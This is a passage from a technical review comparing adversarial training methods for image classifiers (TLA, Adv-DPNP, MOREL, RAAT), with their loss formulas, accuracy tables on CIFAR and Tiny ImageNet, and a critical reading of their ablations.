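Adversarial images don't update the prototypes directly, much as a stop-gradient protects a clean embedding. They can still affect the prototypes indirectly, because the training algorithm includes the KL penalty in the prototype update, and the penalty's gradient through the clean prediction depends on the adversarial prediction.

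MOREL, which Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, proposed and later revised, has both a pairing penalty and a contrastive term. During training, an extra layer reduces each embedding to 128 numbers, and the pairing penalty is the cosine distance between the clean and adversarial results. An attention module then lets images of the same class exchange information before the contrastive term compares them. For an image $j$ with output $t_j$ of length 1, this term is:

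$$-\frac{1}{|P(j)|}\sum_{p \in P(j)} \log \frac{\exp(t_j \cdot t_p/\tau)}{\sum_{q \ne j}\exp(t_j \cdot t_q/\tau)}$$

The set $P(j)$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the term distinguishes near images from distant ones. The numerator rewards similarity within the class, and the denominator penalises similarity to other classes. MOREL adds both terms to an existing method such as TRADES or MART and discards the extra layers after training.

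### What the separating force contributes

The table compares each method with its closest baseline. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255. TLA was tested with 20 steps of PGD from 20 starting points, Adv-DPNP with AutoAttack, and MOREL with 100 steps of PGD, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Method | Dataset | Baseline | Result of baseline | Result of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
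| TLA | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.14 / 45.21 | 86.21 / 50.03 |
| TLA | Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 44.77 / 19.25 | 40.89 / 20.47 |
| Adv-DPNP | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.78 / 48.20 | 84.63 / 49.18 |
| Adv-DPNP | CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 57.91 / 24.98 | 59.77 / 25.39 |
| MOREL | CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.00 / 49.08 | 79.96 / 49.84 |
| MOREL | CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 52.68 / 25.90 | 56.56 / 25.51 |

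TLA mainly improves robustness, and it lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and almost 4 points on Tiny ImageNet. In the same experiments, ALP was less robust than TLA but had higher clean accuracy, at 89.79% on CIFAR-10 and 41.53% on Tiny ImageNet. Given the other differences between the two methods, TLA's added push between classes wasn't enough to bring its clean accuracy up to ALP's.

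Some evidence suggests that the choice of negative affects clean accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, TLA scored 81.02% with a random negative and between 86.38% and 88.32% with the nearest negative from batches of 250 to 2,000 images, with no clear trend by batch size. But random negatives should usually satisfy the margin and switch the triplet loss off, leaving something close to adversarial training, which doesn't explain why clean accuracy fell 6 points below that of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues' main experiments don't include a run with the same positive but no negative, which would show the effect of pushing embeddings away from the negative.

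They measured whether the push changed the embeddings as intended. For adversarial images that the network misclassified, they divided the average distance to clean images of the class they were mistaken for by the average distance within that class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 1.053 with adversarial training to 1.093 with TLA. On Tiny ImageNet it hardly changed, falling from 0.995 to 0.994. The push may have been too weak there, which would explain the small gain in robustness but not the loss of clean accuracy.

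Adv-DPNP's separating term clearly spreads its prototypes apart. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between any two prototypes was 94.5 degrees, close to the highest possible value for ten vectors, 96.4. For the class weights of the network with adversarial training, it was 64.9 degrees. On CIFAR-100, the smallest angle between prototypes was 89.5 degrees, and the highest possible value for 100 classes is 90.6.

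Separating the prototypes keeps images far from the boundaries only if their embeddings also stay close to the prototypes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divided the spread of embeddings within classes by the spread between classes, a ratio that uniform shrinkage doesn't change. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.082 with adversarial training, 0.156 with TRADES and 0.059 with Adv-DPNP. Relative to their spread, the classes were closest together under TRADES, which is what a harmful pairing penalty would produce. But MART had both a lower ratio (0.099) and lower clean accuracy than TRADES, so the ratio is a poor guide to clean accuracy across methods.

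Adv-DPNP improves clean accuracy over adversarial training by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.86 on CIFAR-100. If the networks' mistakes are independent, these gains are about 1.6 and 2.7 standard errors. Standard adversarial training uses only adversarial images, while Adv-DPNP also trains on clean ones, which alone could raise clean accuracy. No experiment removes only the separating term, so its contribution is unknown.

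Of the three methods, only MOREL has an ablation that isolates the separating term. Removing the contrastive term and its attention module from a CIFAR-10 network built on MART reduced accuracy under PGD by about 0.15 points (15 images out of 10,000), which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

The small effect is unsurprising, because the contrastive term's weight is about one-millionth of the weight on the main loss. The batches are also small. In a random batch of eight CIFAR-100 images, each image has only a 7% chance of appearing with another of its class, so for most images the term would have nothing to pull closer. In the space where the term operates, the average distance within a class was still about 90% of the distance between classes. The ablation therefore shows that a very weak separating force does very little, and a stronger one might do more.

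MOREL's gains in clean accuracy must come from something else, perhaps the cosine penalty or the batch size. The baselines kept their original training settings, and Hotegni and Peitz found that small batches made MOREL more robust. Their AutoAttack figures don't resolve this question, because they report both 69.91% and 45.27% for what appears to be the same network. The higher figure exceeds the network's 50.18% under 20 steps of PGD, a weaker attack, and the lower one equals its result under Square Attack alone.

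### Consistency between interpolated images

*Robust Alignment* (2026) starts from a different diagnosis. Wang and colleagues think the conflict between clean and robust accuracy arises because adversarial training asks for the same output however much an image changes. For a representation $h$ and a perturbation Δ, the proportional shift that they want instead is:

$$h(x + \mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x + \Delta) - h(x)\big), \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1$$

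Half the perturbation should therefore cause half the change at every layer. A representation that doesn't change at all also satisfies the equation, so this requirement is compatible with pairing.

They present the equation as a goal and train with a different term, which they call DICAR. It takes two random crops or flips of an image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, and makes an adversarial copy of each. It then blends the two copies and compares the prediction for the blend with the same blend of the clean predictions:

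$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta\dot x' + (1-\beta)\ddot x'\big),\; \beta\,p(\dot x) + (1-\beta)\,p(\ddot x)\Big)$$

JS is a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and β is a random number between 0 and 1. If the clean predictions for "cat" are 0.9 and 0.7 and β is 0.25, the target for the blended adversarial image is 0.75.

When β is 1, DICAR compares the prediction for an adversarial image with the prediction for its original, so it is an ordinary pairing penalty. Wang and colleagues draw β from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so training often comes close to this case. The penalty acts only on final predictions, although the goal covers every layer. Their theoretical argument for it takes the limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero, so it doesn't directly apply to perturbations of up to 8/255.

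The full method, RAAT, also changes the classification loss for images that the network misclassifies even when the perturbation is limited to a tenth of its usual size. For those images, it uses the smaller limit. The pivot loss and TRADES can pull adversarial predictions toward incorrect predictions on clean images. RAAT avoids this by applying DICAR only when the network classifies the clean image correctly.

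The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT, an earlier method, matches the predictions for two adversarial copies made from different crops or flips of an image.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
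| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

RAAT is more robust than adversarial training in all six settings, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy is at most 0.1 points lower and up to 2.0 points higher. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of Cons-AT in three settings, equal in one and lower in two. Blending images may therefore add little to clean accuracy beyond what the older consistency penalty in Cons-AT provides.

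Wang and colleagues also tested a second version, RAAT++, which borrows parts of MART's loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it did better under PGD than the first version but had only 79.70% clean accuracy. In summarizing their improvements, they use the better version for each measure, so no single network achieves all the listed gains.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, weakening the perturbations near the boundary and adding DICAR each improved both clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues also added the method to ReBAT, a stronger recent baseline that averages the network's weights over training. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.8 and 0.5 points.

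These gains in clean accuracy are much smaller than those reported for AR-AT, the method with a stop-gradient and separate normalisation. Wang and colleagues don't compare RAAT with AR-AT. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT's clean accuracy was about 4 points higher than RAAT's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 1 point higher. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 9 points higher and its robust accuracy about 2 points lower. Training settings differed between the two papers, so a fair comparison would require running both methods with the same settings.
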